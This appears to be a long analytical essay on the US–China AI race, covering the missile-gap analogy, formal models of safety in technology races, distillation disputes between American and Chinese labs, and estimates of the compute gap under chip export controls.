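Claims to be ahead and claims to be behind can support the same policy. In May 2026 the White House planned an order that would let developers submit advanced models for government review before release. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recounts that Trump postponed it on 21 May, reportedly because David Sacks objected. Trump explained that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way, according to Ferguson. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. In July Kimi K3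 prompted Sacks to warn that the country could lose the race, and this warning also became an argument against regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had already argued that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Sacks and Trump may each have believed what they said, since the public gap did narrow between May and July. But if people treat both a lead and a lag as reasons not to regulate, their policy tells us little about the size of the gap.

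Chip sellers can also argue for looser export controls whichever way the race is going. They can say that the controls have failed if China is nearly level, or that a few more chips will do no harm if it is far behind. Developers who compete with Chinese companies have an interest in tighter controls. Amodei argued for them in early 2025 by warning about what an authoritarian government would do if it matched the United States in AI. Axios judged that July that the "beat China" message was coming largely from inside the industry.

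Being ahead also helps in diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could have productive talks with China about AI "because we are in the lead". An official who has said this publicly cannot easily announce a few months later that the lead is gone.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. The Cipher Brief reports that when DeepSeek released V4, it acknowledged trailing the best American models by roughly three to six months. A company looking for customers has little reason to exaggerate its own lag, so that estimate is a reasonable minimum. CAISI's tests of V4 Pro suggested a longer lag.

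### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the supposed gap came from comparing the missiles the United States planned to build with a mistaken forecast of the missiles the Soviet Union would build.

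The fear began with real achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, the SS-6, and weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, before the United States had done either. In November the Gaither Report, a secret report by a committee that President Eisenhower had commissioned, warned that the Soviet Union could have a "significant" ICBM force by the end of 1959, able to destroy American bombers in a surprise attack. Parts of the report soon leaked to the press, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021).

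In December 1957 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. They had good evidence about the missile, because they could monitor test flights, but almost none about production. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and in February 1959 he announced mass production. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that the agency's analysts accepted the announcement as fact that June.

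A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August 1959 it had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace rather than as a crash effort. The agencies accepted this and lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high. The table compares their February 1960 forecast with Parkinson and Potter's figures from later analysis.

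| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

American analysts searched for Soviet missile launchers in the field and found none. In early 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites, confirmed only the test range, and judged four others possible. CIA analysts also estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and they saw no sign of construction on that scale. But American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles could have been somewhere else. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer, wrote in a 1968 paper that the estimators had decided they could not treat the absence of firm evidence as evidence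 of absence. In February 1961, Sherman Kent, the head of the CIA's estimates board, dictated a note that called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He explained that the agencies would rather have given no numbers, but the threat was too important for them to refuse. Both documents are in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

Each military service tended to judge the Soviet threat in the way that suited its own interests. In the estimate of August 1960, the Air Force, which operated the American bombers and land-based missiles, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy forecast 200, and the director of the CIA settled on 400. The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter describe as supporting the short-term interests of the services. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* argues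 that alarm over Soviet missiles also helped the Democrats running for president in 1960, and that John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend. But Kennedy could not have had proof that he was wrong, because the government had none either.

That proof came from several sources. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane whose targets included suspected missile sites, and flights over the country ended. In August the new Corona satellites returned their first usable photographs, which were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. By September the agencies had identified only three ICBM complexes with certainty, all still under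 construction. They cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), though the Air Force still estimated about 50. According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof that no ICBMs were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia came only with a satellite mission late that year.

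The analysts had the SS-6's weight and the size of its warhead about right, and they knew from good test results that it flew reliably. They assumed that a rival with a working missile would mass-produce it. But the SS-6 was huge, needed vast support facilities, and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. In about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

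Meanwhile, the United States went from 40 ICBMs in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the mistaken belief in Soviet superiority pushed it into this build-up. The belief probably helped start the build-up but can't fully explain it, because nearly all of those missiles came after the agencies had corrected their estimate. Wohlstetter (1974) showed that American analysts later underestimated Soviet missile deployments, and for much longer than the missile gap had lasted.

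The comparison with AI holds best for judging a state's power from test results. Outsiders can measure how well a Chinese model writes code, much as the CIA could measure how far the SS-6 flew, and still be wrong about what the Chinese state will do with it. The comparison fails on counting. Satellites could photograph ICBM launch sites, which needed railway lines and large buildings and took about two years to build. They can also photograph data centres, but not the models inside, which are files that their owners can copy in any number. Once analysts knew the number of launchers, they knew most of what they needed about the threat, but a count of models or chips would not show how good the models were or how well anyone used them. The photographs also stayed useful for months, whereas a single release can make a comparison of AI models out of date.

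Outsiders today can run many of their rival's products themselves, which the CIA could not do in 1959. A mistake as large as estimating 200 launchers when there were four is therefore less likely for public models. For secret models, governments may again be reasoning from boasts and the absence of evidence.

### Would knowing make the race safer?

Formal models of technology races are less reassuring than the missile gap, which suggests that accurate information calms rivals down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a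 disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so when μ is 2, a weak team may be unable to catch a strong one even if it takes no precautions.

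Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra ε chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

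s = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *s* = Δ/*e* before the second team finds it worthwhile to overtake. The smaller the lead, the more risk the leader has to take to stay ahead.

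If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, because they fear that they are behind. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
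| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the pattern matters. The race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If they do know their own, also knowing one another's makes the race safer when enmity is low and cutting corners can easily make up for a lack of capability, but usually makes it more dangerous when enmity is high. The model's weakest assumption is probably that the highest score always wins, because in real research a team that is behind sometimes wins by luck.

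Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this assumption. In their model two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

P = e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

Here *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive small leads are. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows, the state with the higher *k* becomes nearly certain to win.

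Open information may then show states that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they cut safety drastically to win. When small leads are decisive, the second effect is stronger and openness is more dangerous than secrecy; otherwise openness is safer. In the example the researchers plot, the safer option changes at *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. They again find that states would be safest if they did not know even their own capability, though no government could choose this.

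The researchers illustrate their model with four historical cases. A large gap hidden by secrecy led to a dangerous race over ICBMs, while a large gap that everyone could see persuaded most states to accept the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The launch of Sputnik revealed a small gap and set off the space race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons and so provoked no race with its rivals. The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. The model also leaves out bluffing. Its states either know a rival's capability or don't, but Khrushchev bluffed during the ICBM race.

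On this account, people who believe that a lead of a few months in AI could decide everything have the most to fear from an accurate public scoreboard, since it would show two countries close together, while people who think small leads matter little should welcome one. Evidence about how real people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a short, simplified race made less safe choices. This finding comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis, and the risk in the race fell on the individual player, not on everyone.

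A state might be able to see how strong its rival is but not whether the rival has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm can stop for good at any time. If each sees at once when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay, the first to stop loses ground while the rival keeps racing, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

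Even here, more transparency does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is very low, both race to disaster. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Even faster news makes stopping safe again.

In a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Both firms would be safe if they moved at *g*. But each new model stays hidden for a time *L* before release, so a firm that cheats can race unseen for that long and build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). If safety research moves at half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating firm gains a lead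 equal to three months of progress at top speed. When the danger is low, mutual restraint fails however short the delay. When it is moderate, restraint survives only if *L* is below a certain limit, and when it is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay.

The paper's remedy is to shorten the delay, for instance by having outside evaluators work inside the companies, such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model care only about profit and lose equally from a disaster, which may not be true of two governments. Neither government would easily let the other's inspectors into its laboratories. The protocol that Bessent announced in May 2026 has the narrower aim of keeping the most powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups.

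## Why do leads in AI models shrink?

By Epoch's measure, Chinese developers took 14 months to overtake GPT-4, the longest they have needed for any American model. DeepSeek took about four months to respond to o1, the OpenAI model that introduced a new way of training in September 2024. Followers can move this quickly because they do not have to repeat all of the leader's work. They get some of it from published papers, downloadable models and people who change jobs, and some through copying or theft. They can also gain a lot just from learning that a method works.

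### Papers, open models and people

Published research gives rivals access to a company's ideas. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by Google researchers, described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Arbel and Tokson recount how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used the design to overtake Google in generative AI. But a paper does not supply the compute, training data or engineering needed to make an idea work at large scale, and OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years after Google's paper. Companies can also keep ideas from rivals by publishing less. For example, OpenAI said little about how it had built o1.

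An open-weight release lets other developers use a finished model without paying for the original training. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, an open-weight family from the American company Meta. After R1's release, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds the same exchange on a larger scale, with Chinese developers making extensive use of American open models while Qwen and DeepSeek models spread quickly through developer communities. American laboratories also released open-weight models after R1, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

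Weights do not reveal the training data or the failed experiments behind a model, so they are much more useful to a follower for adapting the current model than for building the next one. They also help only up to the level of the best open model. The strongest American models are closed and the best open ones are now Chinese, so open weights probably do little today to help Chinese companies match the American frontier, though they do more for everyone behind those companies.

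People know things that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed and which odd results their team has learned to ignore. Gilli and Gilli (2019) call this tacit knowledge in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a study of weapons published in *International Security*. An engineer with 30 years in manufacturing may recognise that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Such knowledge spreads best face to face, so the obvious way to get it is to hire people who have it.

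A defector from the F-117 or F-35 project, however, could have supplied only a fraction of the know-how, because about 50 engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft and more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. An AI researcher who changes jobs probably takes a larger share of the important know-how, because one person can understand a new training method from end to end. But the research Qian cites suggests few people are moving from the United States to China.

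Theft could transfer the most capability at once. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who copied it would have the whole model, though not the knowledge to build its successor or the chips to run it for millions of users. Arbel and Tokson think AI companies are easier targets than the classified government sites that hold nuclear secrets, especially when the companies are hurrying. They cite one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company and suspect that others have gone undetected. Outsiders can't tell how much theft has helped rivals catch up so far.

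### Distillation and the accusations

Distillation gives the follower a model's answers to train on, not the model itself, though American officials sometimes call it theft too. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

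Distillation helps with only part of building a model. Developers first pretrain a model on huge amounts of data, which gives it its general abilities and takes most of the compute, and then refine particular skills in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), links distillation to post-training and to the smaller releases between flagship models. A follower can gain coding or reasoning skills through distillation, but it still needs a capable model of its own to start from. It also has to wait until it can use the stronger model, so distillation alone can't eliminate the lag. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on distillation too much could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

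The dispute over unauthorised distillation grew during 2026. In February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested the outputs of OpenAI's models.

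Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distilling its models through a further 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). By September, Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges had reached nearly 200 million, about 12 times the February figure. Part of the increase may come from better detection.

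The US government adopted the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He also acknowledged that the resulting models do not replicate the full capabilities of the American ones, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports.

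On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a stronger statement. Their joint advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build models (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost, because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly obtained through distillation.

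China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, that a spokesperson called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Much of this response addresses whether distillation is wrong, not whether the six companies did what the advisory describes. Moonshot had made a more specific denial in July, telling a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot also distilled Claude, since a better architecture can improve pretraining while distillation improves post-training.

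It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic can count exchanges on its own systems but can't see how much another company's model improved as a result, so it has much better evidence of the copying than of its effect. It also has a motive to believe the effect is large, since distillation would explain how Chinese models kept improving despite the export controls Anthropic supports.

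American companies had strengthened their safeguards against distillation by the autumn of 2026, which provides a rough test of how much distillation matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the safeguards had slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI. Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly for this reason. So distillation probably mattered a good deal. But Z.AI still released a smaller upgrade that month, and Moonshot reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta instead. One company's safeguards do less to protect a national lead if its competitors' models remain easy to distill.

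### How o1 helped DeepSeek

Earlier language models began answering a question straight away. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning first, so that it could use more compute to get better answers. Researchers had long speculated that this would work. OpenAI kept its methods mostly secret, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release settled the most important question, whether the approach could work at scale. Competitors could then redirect their efforts to a target they knew they could reach. DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in the same way, in January 2025.

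Proof of this kind spares a follower the cost of projects that turn out to be impossible, which Gilli and Gilli count among the main advantages of imitation. The follower learns where to put its money and people, but not how to solve the problems it will meet. Proof is also much more persuasive than an idea on paper. The German navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903, but its yards kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Britain commissioned such a ship, HMS Dreadnought, in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years.

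DeepSeek published R1's method along with the model, and seems to have found most of it independently. The main step was reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model attempts mathematics and programming problems and gets a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct. The algorithm came from a paper DeepSeek published in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have trained on it.

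There are more signs of copying in V3, the general model on which DeepSeek built R1. Arbel and Tokson point out that V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces GPT-4's jokes, so its training data must have included text from OpenAI's models. By then the web contained a lot of such text, and DeepSeek could have picked it up unintentionally. The American agencies allege deliberate copying through organised campaigns by DeepSeek against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. If they are right, the campaigns overlapped with at least the last weeks of work on R1.

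So DeepSeek probably got some of its data from American models and its confidence that the approach would work from o1, while the training method was largely its own. Nobody outside the company can quantify how much each contributed. Stopping distillation would have cut off only the data. OpenAI would have had to keep o1 secret to avoid showing that the approach worked.

The episode also suggests why the lag was so much shorter after o1 than after GPT-4. Arbel and Tokson argue that much of the American lead before o1 came from chips, data and the money to train very large models. After o1, competition shifted towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate with less compute. A lead based on a clever idea seems easier to close than one based on scale.

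### Does speeding up the leader speed up the follower?

From cases like this, Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems. They suggest that a leader who accelerates "may well pull in competitors" rather than pull away from them. If so, a government that races to increase its lead also speeds up its rival's progress, which would undercut the usual argument for racing.

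There are two claims here. One is that the follower speeds up when the leader does, and the other is that the gap narrows. A simple model shows how they differ. Suppose the leader advances at pace *L*, the follower's own research would advance it at pace *f*, and leaked knowledge lets the follower close a fraction *c* of the remaining gap each month. The gap then settles where the leader's extra pace exactly offsets the leakage:

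gap = (L − f) / c

Dividing by *L* turns this into a lag in months:

lag = (1 − f/L) / c

The table starts with invented numbers that set the leader's original pace at 1 and give a lag of five months. It then changes those numbers.

| Case | *L* | *f* | *c* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 5 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 2 | 0.5 | 10% | 7.5 months |
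| Both double their pace | 2 | 1 | 10% | 5 months |
| The leader doubles its pace and knowledge leaks twice as fast | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 3.8 months |

In every case the follower ends up advancing as fast as the leader, but this doesn't mean the lag shrinks. When the leader accelerates and nothing else changes, the lag grows. It shrinks only if knowledge leaks faster or the follower's own research speeds up by a larger proportion than the leader's. A leader in a hurry may release models sooner and guard them less carefully. A frightened rival may spend more, so talk of a race can help create one. The leader's breakthroughs may also become cheaper to reproduce, as happened with o1.

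So far, the lag looks fairly steady rather than shrinking. UK AISI's estimates of it fell somewhat by the middle of 2026, but the lag in Epoch's comparison that autumn was close to its average for 2023 to 2025. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that advantages in AI "evaporate in months" and cites a performance gap between the two countries that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But percentage gaps are a poor guide to the lag in months, and catching up with last year's model does not help much if the leader has a new one. The steady lag fits Arbel and Tokson's claim that leads are temporary better than their suggestion that acceleration narrows them.

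Anthropic agrees that knowledge leaks but treats the leaks as gaps that policy can close. It says Chinese models are close because of talent, access to restricted American chips, and distillation, and it expects that cutting off the chips and the distillation could secure the lead of one to two years that it wants. In the model above, that would lower both *f* and *c*. The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot are some evidence that *c* can fall. But safeguards against distillation do not stop rivals from using published ideas or learning that a method works, so a two-year lead would depend mostly on compute. The lead could also grow without any policy if AI came to do much of the research, because the leader's pace would then depend on the size of its lead.

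### Stealth aircraft and software

The best evidence that a lead can last despite determined copying comes from weapons. Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation saves time and money only if the follower has the industry and skills to use what it learns and the leader's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions held before the First World War. When Britain's Dreadnought appeared, Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had neglected several of the technologies needed. It still built comparable ships within a few years, in part by drawing on its steel and chemical industries. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two navies hit their targets at similar rates, with 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones.

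China had far more help with stealth fighters. Hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth aircraft. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia, recruited engineers from Western companies and bought engines and radars abroad. It began developing the J-20 in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017, but the plane was still inferior to the American F-22 of 2005. The J-20's shape made it easier to detect from the side and rear, and its engines were underpowered even though China had spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015.

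Gilli and Gilli argue that advanced weapons are hard to copy because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a tiny fault in any of them can ruin the whole aircraft. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil its stealth. Engineers learn to deal with such problems by building and testing, so blueprints leave out much of what they know. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The US Navy needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a nuclear warhead material that the country had made in the 1980s, because few records survived and most of the experts had left.

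Their evidence ends in early 2019, and some of their reports of the J-20's faults come from anonymous sources. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) adds that they say little about the legitimate arms trade, where voluntary cooperation in production may spread know-how better than spying does. If that is right, open research and shared software may have done more for Chinese AI than any theft. But if access to designs were enough to copy a weapon, the large contrast between the battleship and the fighter would be hard to explain.

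AI models meet the first of the two conditions, at least for China, whose laboratories Anthropic itself credits with world-class talent. A country without such laboratories could do little with the same leaks. On the second condition, models are closer to published software than to stealth aircraft. A new training method may fit in a few pages, and a follower can test it on a small model before paying to train a large one. Stolen weights would be even more useful than stolen blueprints, because a copied model works as well as the original, but a thief with blueprints still has to learn to build the aircraft.

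AI models are also complex in a different way from fighter jets. Kimi K3 has far more parameters than the F-22 has parts, but engineers don't design each parameter individually, and a model usually works well even if many of them are slightly off. A follower with the right method, data and compute can therefore build a good model without copying the leader's exact choices. It also gets test results quickly and doesn't risk crashing an aircraft if it makes a mistake.

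Parts of AI development resemble stealth because they depend on experience that a team builds up over many attempts. These include preparing data, training a very large model for weeks or months, and diagnosing failures along the way. Distillation may even keep a follower from gaining that experience. Anthropic cites a former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. Chip-making machines resemble stealth even more closely, and Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in that technology have lasted for decades.

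Military use may be the hardest part of AI to copy. Gilli and Gilli expected that countries putting AI into weapons would need heavy investment across many fields and a lot of trial and error. An army that obtained its rival's best model would still have to connect it to its own sensors and weapons, train people to use it, and find out where it fails.

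## Can chip controls make a lead last?

A follower that learns a new training method still needs hardware to run it on, and very few companies can make that hardware. Compute is therefore the strongest candidate for an AI advantage that lasts despite a rival's efforts to erase it. The United States has acted on this idea since October 2022, when it banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. Chinese laboratories have still stayed within months of American ones. People who want looser controls take this as proof that the policy has failed, while people who want tighter controls blame its loopholes.

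### Why the chips are hard to copy

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs its chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC uses lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Finer patterns fit more computing power into each chip. The finest need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. A chipmaker with older machines can print finer patterns, though not the finest, by printing the same layer several times. This takes longer and ruins more chips. Even a company with the right machines needs years to build a factory and more time to learn to run it well.

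Chinese chipmakers have had to manage without EUV machines. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have acquired at least one in 2019 if export restrictions had not stopped the sale, and could then have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. In late 2025 SMIC was still stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation of manufacturing, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia last used that generation for the A100, which it released in 2020.

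McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expects the gap to grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Huawei's plans showed that its 2026 chips would perform worse than its best 2025 chip. McGuire suspects that SMIC could not make the older chip well, and that TSMC had illicitly made most or all of the supply of it.

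Huawei hopes to make up for its weaker chips by producing more of them. McGuire generously assumed that it would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is making more and better chips every year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly estimates under 4% for 2026, and says Huawei's share could be around 1% by 2028 without access to foreign memory. AI chips need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, which China cannot yet make at scale and which the United States has restricted since December 2024.

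All these figures compare one company with another, so they leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Weaker chips become a bigger handicap as projects grow. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, which would take more energy and harder engineering. It predicted that the controls would hurt more as companies trained models on larger clusters of chips.

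### How large is the compute gap?

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute range from 3:1 to nearly 50:1, mostly because the estimators count different things.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10% (excerpted in QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race*, 2026). Dan Wang, who doubts that the race has a finish line, wrote in The Freedom Frequency after the November 2026 elections that the United States has about seven times as much compute capacity as China. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, but Kahl's percentages give the same ratio.

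The gap is larger when measured by chip ownership. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That is half of Kahl's figure for China, but the two estimates are probably compatible, because Epoch counted chips bought by customers in mainland China and seems to have left out most of those smuggled in or rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, and adding them would raise its share from 5% to nearly 8%. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, puts rented chips at about a fifth of the total, and adding those too brings the share close to 10%. This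 is only a rough check because the dates of the estimates do not quite match.

The elevenfold figure in Anthropic's May 2026 paper is a forecast, so it does not conflict with Kahl's estimate of what each side has now. It applies only if Washington tightens its restrictions on Chinese access to American compute. Anthropic attributes the figure to a study it does not name.

Other estimates measure different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips, with 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, and notes that the gap in computing power is larger. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that China has about 15% of the world's compute and countries other than the United States and China have 10%, which leaves about 75% for the United States. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, considers only chips produced in 2026.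 It estimates an American advantage of 21 to 49 times if China gets no foreign chips, depending on how precisely the chips do their arithmetic.

| Estimate | American advantage | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 3 to 1 | Number of chips, end of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | 5 to 1 | Share of world compute |
| Kahl, in QOSHE | 7 to 1 | Share of world compute that each country's firms control |
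| Wang, in The Freedom Frequency | 7 to 1 | Compute capacity, with no method given |
| Anthropic | 11 to 1 | Future access to compute if the United States tightens controls |
| Epoch AI | 14 to 1 | Chips that five American companies own, against all Chinese buyers |
| Institute for Progress | 21–49 to 1 | Chips produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling to China |
| McGuire | About 25 to 1 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 |

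Seven to one is a reasonable figure for what each country can use today. The much higher ratios for new production suggest that the gap will widen if China has to rely on its own factories, which it has not had to do so far.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

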